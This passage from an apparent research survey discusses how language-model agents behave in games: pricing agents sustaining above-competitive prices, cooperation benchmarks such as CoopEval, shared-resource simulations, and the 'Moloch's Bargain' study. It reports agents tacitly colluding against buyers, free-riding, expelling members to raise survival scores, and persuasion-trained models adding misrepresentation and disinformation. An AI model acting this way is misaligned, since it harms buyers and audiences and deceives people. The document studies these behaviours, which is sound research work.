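The condition about scales matters too. Suppose the agents in the B-or-S game cooperate perfectly by maximising the sum of their rewards, but deployer 2 has multiplied its agent's rewards by three. The agent's preferences are unchanged, so its individual alignment is still perfect. The agents compare $4 + 3 = 7$ for B with $2 + 6 = 8$ for S and choose S, although B has the higher total for the deployers. Deployer 2 gains from the exaggeration, so it has a reason to misstate its interest here too.

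None of the four measures includes people who have no agent. In the variant of the booking game where joint aggression gives each agent 4, the deployers could reach their highest possible average while the diners lost 4.

### Mediators at the design stage

Researchers have tested mediators and contracts that operate while language-model agents play. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening earlier, when deployers are still choosing their agents. In the negotiation example, a platform could ban the price tool. Both deployers would then choose cheap models, and their total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. But deployer 2 would drop from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would have no reason to accept the ban voluntarily.

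A mediator can also promise payments. In the communication example, suppose it offers deployer 1 a bonus of 6 if deployer 1 chooses free-form language and deployer 2 chooses the structured format. Free-form language is then always better for deployer 1, who gets 5 instead of −2 if deployer 2 also chooses it and 4 instead of 3 if deployer 2 chooses the structured format. Deployer 2 therefore chooses free-form language too, and the mediator never has to pay. This outcome favours deployer 1, but a mediator that tossed a coin and recommended the same format to both would give each an expected payoff of 4. A platform that knows more about its users than the deployers do could instead influence their designs through the information it releases.

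Each method requires either authority over the deployers or information that they lack. A marketplace that controls access and fees could impose bans or payments, but Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that open-source and decentralised systems often have nobody with that control. They also acknowledge that a poorly designed intervention could stifle innovation or do more harm than good. They measure welfare as the sum of the deployers' payoffs, and suggest adding other affected parties to the model as players or stakeholders. Diners without an agent would still have no action to choose, so they would benefit reliably only if the mediator's objective included their losses.

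## Pricing agents: an equilibrium that suits the sellers and harms the buyers

Restraint between booking agents would help diners as well as the agents, but when agents set prices, restraint means not undercutting a rival, so customers pay more. Pricing also suits experiments because researchers can calculate both the competitive price and the price a cartel would choose.

### Two kinds of price competition

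In the simplest model, which goes back to Joseph Bertrand in 1883, sellers offer identical goods and every customer buys from the cheapest. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with two sellers and demand for 1,000 units. Each unit costs 0.10 to make, no customer will pay more than 0.36, and prices move in steps of 0.013. If both sellers charge 0.36, each makes a profit of 130. If one drops its price to 0.347, it takes the whole market and makes 247.

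If both sellers charge $k$ steps above cost, each earns $13k/2$. A seller that undercuts by one step earns $13(k-1)$, which is more whenever $k$ is above 2. So in a single round, the only shared prices that neither seller would move from are 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

With differentiated goods, some customers stay with a seller that charges slightly more, so competition is milder. Most of the experiments use this formula for the share of customers who buy from seller $i$:

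$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}$$

Here $a$ is the value of the product, $\mu$ is how much customers' tastes vary, and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. The usual settings are $a = 2$, $\mu = 0.25$ and a cost of 1 per unit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives the two benchmark prices. A seller that takes its rival's price as given does best at $p = 1 + \mu/(1-q)$, which gives an equilibrium price of 1.473. A monopolist owning both products would charge $p = 1 + \mu/(1-2q)$, which gives 1.925.

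The table shows how these prices affect 100 customers. The buyers' column is the value they get from their purchases minus what they pay. The figures are rounded.

| Prices | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Buyers | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| Seller 1 cuts to 1.662, seller 2 stays at 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.1 | 45.7 | 106.9 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

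### High prices without an agreement

The sellers face the same kind of dilemma as the booking agents, and repetition offers the same way out. Suppose each seller charges 1.925 until the other cuts its price, and then charges 1.473 forever. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, analyse this form of grim trigger. It sustains the high price if each seller's discount factor satisfies

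$$\gamma \;\geq\; \frac{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}}}{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{comp}}}$$

where the three profits are those from cutting first, from both charging the high price, and from competing. With the profits in the table, γ has to be at least about 0.4. The sellers need no messages and no contract. Each only has to see the other's price and expect retaliation.

If a seller notices a cut only half the time, its rival has more reason to cheat, and the required γ rises to almost 0.6. Adding sellers also raises it. In the identical-goods market, a cheat always gains the whole market, but the share of the cartel's profit it gives up shrinks as the number of sellers grows, so the threshold is 0.47 with two sellers, 0.65 with three and 0.79 with five. These calculations identify when high prices are possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether learning agents reach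 them.

### The first experiments

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues put Q-learning agents into the differentiated market. Each agent chose its price according to what both sellers had charged in the previous period, just enough memory to retaliate. Training ended when each agent's preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. The agents settled above the competitive price. They answered a price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, although nobody had programmed them to punish. Sceptics replied that no firm would wait for such long training, and that competitors could easily exploit the trained agents.

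Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested agents that had not been trained for the pricing task. They gave each of two GPT-4 agents an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the last 100 periods of market history, and the agent's own notes from earlier periods. The agents did not know the demand formula or that the rival was a program, and they could communicate only through prices. The researchers did 21 runs of 300 periods with each of two prompts. One prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. With both prompts, the agents set prices above the competitive level over the last 50 periods. With the profitability prompt, total profits came close to the monopoly level. The result also held for the newer GPT-5.2.

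To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price, so concern about price wars is at least part of the cause. The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. When a rival's price was lower by 1, the agent's predicted price in the next period was only about 0.10 lower under the profitability prompt and 0.02 lower under the other prompt. This response is much milder than grim trigger, and an agent that loosely tracks its rival's price would produce the same pattern.

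### Why the kind of regret matters

Regret guarantees are one way to tell which learning algorithms are safe for buyers. Low external regret leads to coarse correlated equilibrium, and low swap regret leads to correlated equilibrium. In price competition, these two kinds of equilibrium can differ greatly.

Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to produce, and the highest price they can charge is 1. In every round, both charge the same random price $x$, which is at least $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$ for any $p$ between $1/e$ and 1. The average price is then $2/e \approx 0.74$, and each seller earns half of it, $1/e \approx 0.37$. A seller that committed to a fixed price $p$ would win the market only when $x$ was higher, so it would earn at most $p \times 1/(ep) = 1/e$, the same as before. Neither seller therefore has any external regret, even though buyers pay far more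 than the production cost.

A seller in this arrangement has high swap regret, because the rule "whenever I would charge $x$, charge slightly less" would win it every sale and almost double its profit. The same reasoning rules out high prices in any correlated equilibrium. A seller that charges the highest price either seller ever charges can sell only when its rival charges that price too, and then it gets only half the customers, so it would earn more by charging one step less. This argument holds whenever the highest price is more than two steps above cost.

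Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, proved both results for any demand that does not rise with price. In a correlated equilibrium between two sellers with equal costs, each earns at most the margin of one price step. In Bichler's market that is 13, compared with 130 at the ceiling. A coarse correlated equilibrium can always give each seller some constant fraction of monopoly profit, however fine the price steps. Two sellers can still sustain high prices if only one of them has low swap regret, but with three or more sellers, two with low swap regret are enough to protect buyers.

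Maiti and colleagues stress that the result shows only that high prices are possible. Some pair of algorithms with low external regret will produce them, but a firm's actual algorithm may not.

### Seven standard algorithms

Bichler and colleagues tested what ordinary algorithms do in the identical-goods market:

| Algorithm | What it learns from | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | Its own profit | Limits external regret |
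| Blum–Mansour regret matching | Its own profit | Limits swap regret |
| UCB | Its own profit | Picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate |
| PPO | Past prices, sales and profits | Adjusts its policy to raise cumulative reward |
| Follow-the-regularised-leader | What every price would have earned | Limits external regret |
| Full-information regret matching | What every price would have earned | Limits swap regret |
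| Weighted fictitious play | The rival's past prices | Best-responds to a forecast of the rival's price |

All 28 pairings, including each algorithm against a copy of itself, ran ten times, for ten million periods each time. Of the 21 markets without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices, and the other, PPO against weighted fictitious play, ended at 0.219. UCB reached competitive prices in five of its seven markets, but ended at 0.166 against PPO and at 0.343, close to the ceiling, against itself.

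The algorithms that limit only external regret also reached competitive prices, although no theorem guarantees this. UCB's guarantee assumes that each price's profits come from a fixed distribution, which isn't true when a rival is also learning.

These end points are a poor guide to the prices buyers would meet in practice. When both algorithms could work out what every price would have earned, they settled within 10,000 periods. Pairs in which neither algorithm could do this took a median of 640,000 periods, which is more than 1,700 years for a shop that changes its prices daily.

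### Language-model agents in the same market

Bichler and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Flash as the seller, in two main designs. The one-price agent follows Fish's set-up and names a price every period after reading the raw history, including the rival's prices. The distribution agent is cheaper to run because it updates only every 25 or 50 periods. At each update, it reads a summary of how its own prices have performed and assigns probabilities to the 21 possible prices. It never sees the rival's prices.

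Buyers kept 95% of the total surplus when two distribution agents competed with each other, but 15% when two one-price agents did. The prompt cannot explain this gap, because the 50-period version used the same profit-oriented instructions as the one-price agent.

The information the agents saw affected their prices much more than whether they named one price or gave a distribution. The researchers changed one component at a time in the differentiated market and scored prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. Agents that named one price scored between 0.92 and 1.01. Switching them to distributions left prices at the monopoly level, while hiding the rival's price, or replacing the raw history with a summary, roughly halved the score. The complete 50-period design scored 0.13. Individual runs varied widely, and each condition had only five.

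The agents' notes changed in the same way. With raw histories and visible rival prices, 96–99% of the notes discussed the rival, for instance how it might respond to a price cut, compared with 3–6% with summaries and hidden rival prices.

Hiding information does not reliably prevent high prices, though. In one run, a one-price agent met an agent that gave a distribution over prices every period and could see its rival's prices. The market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 periods, and the distribution agent earned 66% of the profit by sometimes pricing one step below the ceiling. When it could not see its rival's prices, it learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, and the market moved in cycles around an average of 0.26. Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices either. Three one-price agents averaged 0.26, but four kept the price at the ceiling. Each result comes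 from a single run, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

Sellers have a reason to adopt such agents even where prices stay low. Over 2,000 periods, the 25-period distribution agent earned 71–72% of the profit against Exp3, Blum–Mansour regret matching, PPO and UCB, mostly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. The advantage depends on a slow opponent. In one run, an algorithm that could evaluate every price kept its own just below a one-price agent's and took 71% of the profit.

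### How fragile high prices are

Sellers in real markets differ from each other more than the copies in most experiments. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers in the differentiated market, using an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and ten runs per condition:

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one told to maximise immediate profit | 1.62 | 10% |
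| One agent cannot see the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a trained Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning agent that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agents with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

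Prices fell when the agents differed in patience, data or algorithm, as the retaliation model would suggest. They did not fall when the agents differed in model size, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

The percentages for three or more sellers understate how far prices exceeded the competitive level, because they use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, and competition between more sellers should lower prices further. The same demand formula gives competitive prices of about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31 for three, four and five sellers. Prices were 46% above the competitive level with three sellers, 23% with four and still 15% with five. The three agents settled on exactly the price a three-product monopolist would choose.

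The results also depend on the model. With GPT-5-mini, a patient agent and an impatient one still charged 36% more than the competitive price. Withholding the rival's data from one agent did little to lower prices, which were still 42% above the competitive price.

Sellers also vary because some of them are people who set prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models these people as sellers who use rules with low external regret, while the AI agents follow strategies that form an equilibrium of the repeated game. Goods are identical and cost nothing to make, and the highest price is 1. Suppose every agent charges 1 and threatens to charge 0 forever if anyone charges less. If one human tries 0.99, the agents carry out the threat and the price falls to 0.

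Milder threats preserve more of the high price, but only up to a limit. If a seller with no more than the median profit among $N$ switches to a low-regret rule, the average price falls to at most $(\ln N + 1)/N$. That is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. The bound holds because a typical seller in a large market earns little and, in equilibrium, cannot gain by switching. A seller with low regret always captures a fair share of the available profit, so little profit can be available after the switch. If $M$ sellers switch, the bound is $M/e^{M-1}$, or 0.09 for five.

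The bound for a single switch assumes that the agents keep the strategies they chose before the human arrived. Collina and colleagues show that if the agents can adapt to the switch, prices can stay high however many sellers there are. Language-model agents may well be able to adapt. In one of Bichler's runs, a one-price agent faced a simple rule that raised its price after every sale and lowered it otherwise. By period 3 the agent was matching the rule's price, and by period 21 both prices were at the ceiling.

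### Bringing prices down

Garra tried three interventions on two agents running DeepSeek-V3.1, with Fish's two prompts and seven runs per condition. The scores use the scale from 0 for competitive to 1 for monopoly prices:

| Intervention | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Deduction from profit for overcharging | 0.08 | −0.09 |
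| A third seller with random prices near 1.47 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The deduction grows with a seller's accumulated overcharges and with the chance of detection. The agents saw only their reduced profits and did not know the formula, so the intervention worked by changing the reward. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, even measured against the lower competitive price of 1.38 with three sellers. But the third seller also takes customers from the other two, and Garra notes that the result mixes this ordinary competition with any disruption of coordination. The ranking is tentative because it comes from one model and seven runs.

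A direct instruction can have a much larger effect than a warning. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. At that price each seller earns about 2 per 100 customers, compared with 22 under normal competition. A firm has no reason to add this instruction on its own, and a regulator would struggle to check whether it had.

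### Whether to call it collusion

Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law. Keppo and colleagues argue that the price hurts buyers, whatever process produced it.

These high prices harm buyers, but the right remedy depends on how the agents reached them. Two UCB algorithms kept prices near the ceiling without seeing each other's prices, so a ban on sharing price data would not have stopped them. The algorithm also has no mechanism for punishing a rival. Either seller could have gained a great deal by cutting its price, so they were far from a one-round equilibrium. A competent cartel would not have chosen the GPT-5-mini agents' price of 2.31. At that price each seller earns about 24 per 100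 customers, hardly more than under competition and well below the 34 available at the monopoly price, while the buyers' surplus falls from 71.5 to about 11.

The term "collusion" fits best when the prospect of retaliation stops a seller from making a profitable price cut. Fish's rewound runs come closest to showing this. But nobody has established, for those runs or for Bichler's markets, that the agents' strategies are best responses to each other. That would require testing many alternative strategies against the rival's actual reactions. The term "above-competitive pricing" describes all the results without assuming a cause.

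### When cooperation is the externality

For the sellers, raising the price from 1.473 to 1.925 is a textbook success for cooperation, because both earn more and neither exploits the other. But per 100 customers, the buyers lose 38.8 while the sellers together gain 22.9. Like the diners, the buyers are not players in the game, and neither agent's reward includes their loss.

A seller that selfishly cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.662 costs its rival 13.7 but gives the buyers 13.0. Training both agents on the sum of their rewards would have protected the diners in the booking game. Here it would protect the rival but raise both prices to the monopoly level. Cooperation among agents can therefore help or harm outsiders, depending on the market, and an experimenter who records only the agents' payoffs cannot tell which.

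The fault here is that the reward leaves out the buyers' interests. In the differentiated market, a single reward number that included the buyers' surplus would correct this, since welfare falls from 116.1 to 100.2 as prices rise. The same change would not help with identical goods. All 1,000 units sell at any price up to 0.36, so a higher price within that range only moves money from buyers to sellers, and welfare stays at 260. For the reward to favor a lower price there, the designer has to give the buyers' money more weight than the sellers'.

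## Language-model agents in social dilemmas

When pricing agents cooperate with each other, buyers pay higher prices. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse when all act that way. If no outsiders are affected, as in the booking game without its diners, cooperation is good for everyone involved. Researchers use such games to find out whether language models cooperate when they could gain by acting selfishly, and which rules make cooperation more likely.

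### Where the self-interest comes from

A Q-learning agent is self-interested because training adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The language models in most of these experiments receive no reward while they play, and their weights stay the same. The researcher puts the rules, the payoffs and the history of play into a prompt, sometimes adds a goal, and records which action the model names. When such a model is called self-interested, it is usually following an instruction to maximize its own payoff.

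That instruction can change the result completely. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six copies of a model 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every copy paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120, everyone lost their savings with probability $p$. At $p = 0$ there is nothing to prevent, so every unit paid in is wasted. The average copy still paid in these amounts at $p = 0$:

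| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and a selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The original prompt included the statement that the group "must" reach the target, and removing such language made little difference. Two models nearly eliminated the waste when given an added sentence stating that only the player's own cash mattered, but Grok 4.20 kept giving almost everything away.

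Even with the selfish goal, most models changed their contributions little as the risk changed. At $p = 0.1$ the group does best if nobody contributes, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20 units each. Strong risk aversion could explain this. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly contributed more when the risk was higher, going from 8 units at $p = 0.1$ to 20 at $p = 0.9$.

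### CoopEval's four dilemmas

The broadest comparison of ways to get selfish models to cooperate comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. Their prompts contain the instruction to "maximize your total points", leave out the names of the games and label the actions with codes such as A0 and A1. The benchmark has four games:

| Game | What the players choose | All cooperate | All defect | Example of exploitation |
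|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 2 each | 1 each | Defector 3, cooperator 0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | A number from 2 to 5 | 5 each | 2 each | Naming 4 against 5 pays 6 and leaves the other 2 |
| Trust game | Player 1 invests or not, player 2 shares the returns or keeps them | 10 each | 4 each | Investor 0, player 2 gets 20 |
| Public goods game | Each of three players keeps 1 unit or contributes it | 1.5 each | 1 each | Free-rider 2, contributors 1 each |

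In the traveler's dilemma, players who name the same number both receive it. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, but the player who named it gains 2 and the other loses 2. The best response to 5 is therefore 4, the best response to 4 is 3, and so on down to 2. In the public goods game, the contributions grow by half and all three players share the result equally. Played for a single round, each of the four games has only one equilibrium, shown in the "all defect" column.

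Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They ran every match-up three times and rescaled the payoffs so that players score 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate. The average score in single rounds was 0.07. The recent models nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public goods game. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) repeated the single-round prisoner's dilemma with nine models, and again all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

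### How four mechanisms make cooperation an equilibrium

CoopEval adds one of four mechanisms to each game. None of them requires the agents to care about each other.

**Repetition.** After each round, the same players meet again with probability 0.8, and they can see the last three rounds. Grim trigger then works as in the booking game. With full memory, it sustains cooperation when the probability of another round is at least 1/4 in the traveler's dilemma, 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 5/8 in the trust game, so 0.8 is enough for all four.

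In CoopEval's reputation mechanism, players meet new partners every round and see those partners' records. Suppose every agent starts in good standing and loses it by defecting when all its partners are in good standing. If agents cooperate only with partners in good standing, a defector earns less in later rounds, which offsets its gain. To apply this rule, an agent has to know whether a partner's past defection was a justified punishment, which depends on the records of that partner's earlier partners. CoopEval therefore has one version of the mechanism with these extra records and one without.

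Under mediation, each player can delegate its decision to a mediator whose rule is public. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting independently.

Players can agree to a contract with payments that depend on their actions. Suppose each player that cooperates collects 2 from the other. Against a cooperator, cooperation still earns 2 because the payments cancel, while defection earns $3 - 2 = 1$. Against a defector, cooperation earns $0 + 2 = 2$ and defection earns 1. Cooperation is now better whatever the other player does.

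In the last two mechanisms, the models themselves propose the mediators or contracts and vote on them. A contract takes effect only if every player accepts it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, this requires future rounds to be likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four, so the theorem can't predict which outcome the models will reach.

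### What the models did

The scores by game follow from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partners' records only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
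| Reputation, extra records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

When the games are repeated, the grim-trigger thresholds predict these scores poorly. Grim trigger requires the least patience in the traveler's dilemma, which has one of the lowest scores, and the most in the trust game, which has the highest. The trust game's score also doesn't show how the players divide their gains. They receive 20 in total whenever player 1 invests and 8 otherwise, so the score would be just as high if player 2 kept everything.

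Contracts did best mainly because of the public goods game, where 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the unit, whatever the others did. A group often needed only one good proposal. Mediation did worse because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning proposal was sound.

A contract can also redistribute much of the gain. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed. Claude's result varied greatly between runs, but it shows that the total can be high even when one player would have been better off without contracts.

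In the prisoner's dilemma, where the score equals the rate of cooperation, cooperation fell from 77% with a constant partner to 41% with changing partners, and to 36% when the models were also given the extra records required by the theory. The models defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. With the shorter records, cooperation fell from 54% when the chance of another round was 0.7 to 32% when it was 0.9, although a longer expected future should make a good reputation more valuable.

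### What selection favours

Deployers are likely to replace agents that earn little. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let each model's share grow faster the more it earned, over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under mediation and contracts. They could not run this test for reputation. The models did not learn during the simulation; only their shares changed. Exploiters do well only while they can find agents to exploit, but agents that cooperate conditionally do well with each other.

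Selection works against cooperation in some settings. In Huynh's game, all members of a group face the same risk, so the member who contributes least has the highest expected payoff in its group unless loss is certain. In a population of just six agents, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often stopped contributing in the last round. At $p = 0.9$, the groups that selection produced reached their target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share, because with mixing an agent that causes its own group to fail also falls behind agents in other groups.

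### Reasoning and free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared to show that training models to reason at length made them more selfish. In its experiment, seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and each group shared 1.6 times its members' total contributions. Agents could join a group whose members could reward or fine each other. Unlike CoopEval's prompts, these prompts stated no goal.

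| Model | Type | Average contribution | Share contributing 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Traditional | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Traditional | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
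| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

The traditional models contributed more than the reasoning models, but the two groups also differ in other ways. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and found that the reasoning model cooperated less in each case. In mixed groups, the reasoning model o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but the group's total earnings fell as the proportion of reasoning models rose.

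Later results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash defected in single-round games with reasoning on or off. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that recent models without a reasoning mode were also trained on reasoning traces. Another possible explanation is that the models were given an explicit selfish goal, which left them little choice about what to aim for.

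In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across generations of small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google's Flash models. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's reasoning ability was.

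Affonso's sample prompt has the same payoffs as the booking game and a known end after ten rounds, so the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Across the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. The two models' average cooperation rates look similar and don't reveal this difference in the final round.

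Reasoning about self-interest can also lead to cooperation. Kundu and colleagues told models how similar their decisions were to the other player's. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with the switch complete by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. With CoopEval's payoffs, suppose a model treats the similarity score $X$ as the probability that the other player will copy its choice to cooperate, and otherwise expects defection. Cooperation then earns $2X$ on average and defection earns 1, so cooperation is better when $X$ is above 50%. This reasoning is controversial because the model's choice doesn't cause the other player's. Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise, so the signal is open to abuse.

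### Shared resources

A common pool is harder to manage than a payoff table because overuse today reduces what is left tomorrow. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the pool as holding up to 100 units. Each round, each agent privately chooses how much to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to the limit. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units. Five agents can take 10 units each per round indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the pool drops to 80, then to 40, and they empty it in the third round.

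Each agent is told to maximise its own long-run harvest, so destroying the pool defeats even a selfish goal. Few models sustained the pool in the original study. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to an inability to reason about long-term consequences. This is a failure of competence that a better reward would not fix.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents in the fishery write laws as computer code and vote on them. Each agent needed 7 fish per round. When fish were plentiful, laws raised the share of communities that lasted 12 rounds without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, though this increase could be due to chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest setting, the lake could sustain a catch of 28 fish per round, enough for four agents, and laws raised survival only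 from 0% to 2.5%.

Extended reasoning and a treasury stocked in advance each raised the survival rate further, to 27.5%. All eleven communities that survived with extended reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the eleven that survived with a treasury kept all five. Rehm's measure counts a community as surviving even if it has expelled someone, so a group can raise its score by expelling a member.

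### Small tables and familiar games

CoopEval's games give each player at most four actions, and the prompt lists every payoff. Real agents write messages and code, and must estimate the consequences themselves. Models may also recognise a textbook game from its payoffs even when the prompt omits the name. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is partly why their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma.

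Small changes in presentation can matter as much as the incentives. In Huynh's game, one rewording that kept all the rules cut Grok 4.20's average contribution from 35.1 to 20.6. In Rehm's fishery, a law to expel an agent won approval 8% of the time when the preview named that agent, and 55% when the removal would happen later. A cooperation rate from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave once deployed.

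CoopEval's games also leave out people who aren't playing but could be affected by the outcome. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude against people whose interests the agents ignore. For example, a contract that rewards cooperation would also help two sellers keep prices high.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) avoid some of these limits by training models to win over an audience with free-form text. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message. A second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the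 messages for harmful content.

The table shows results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50. The last two columns show the percentage of messages containing misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Gain | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
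| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Populist rhetoric in the election task rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose by less than half a point. These harms grew even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

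The abstract reports relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute changes. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, but from a low base, and Llama's fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by 5.7%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The gains in persuasion look more robust, since real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

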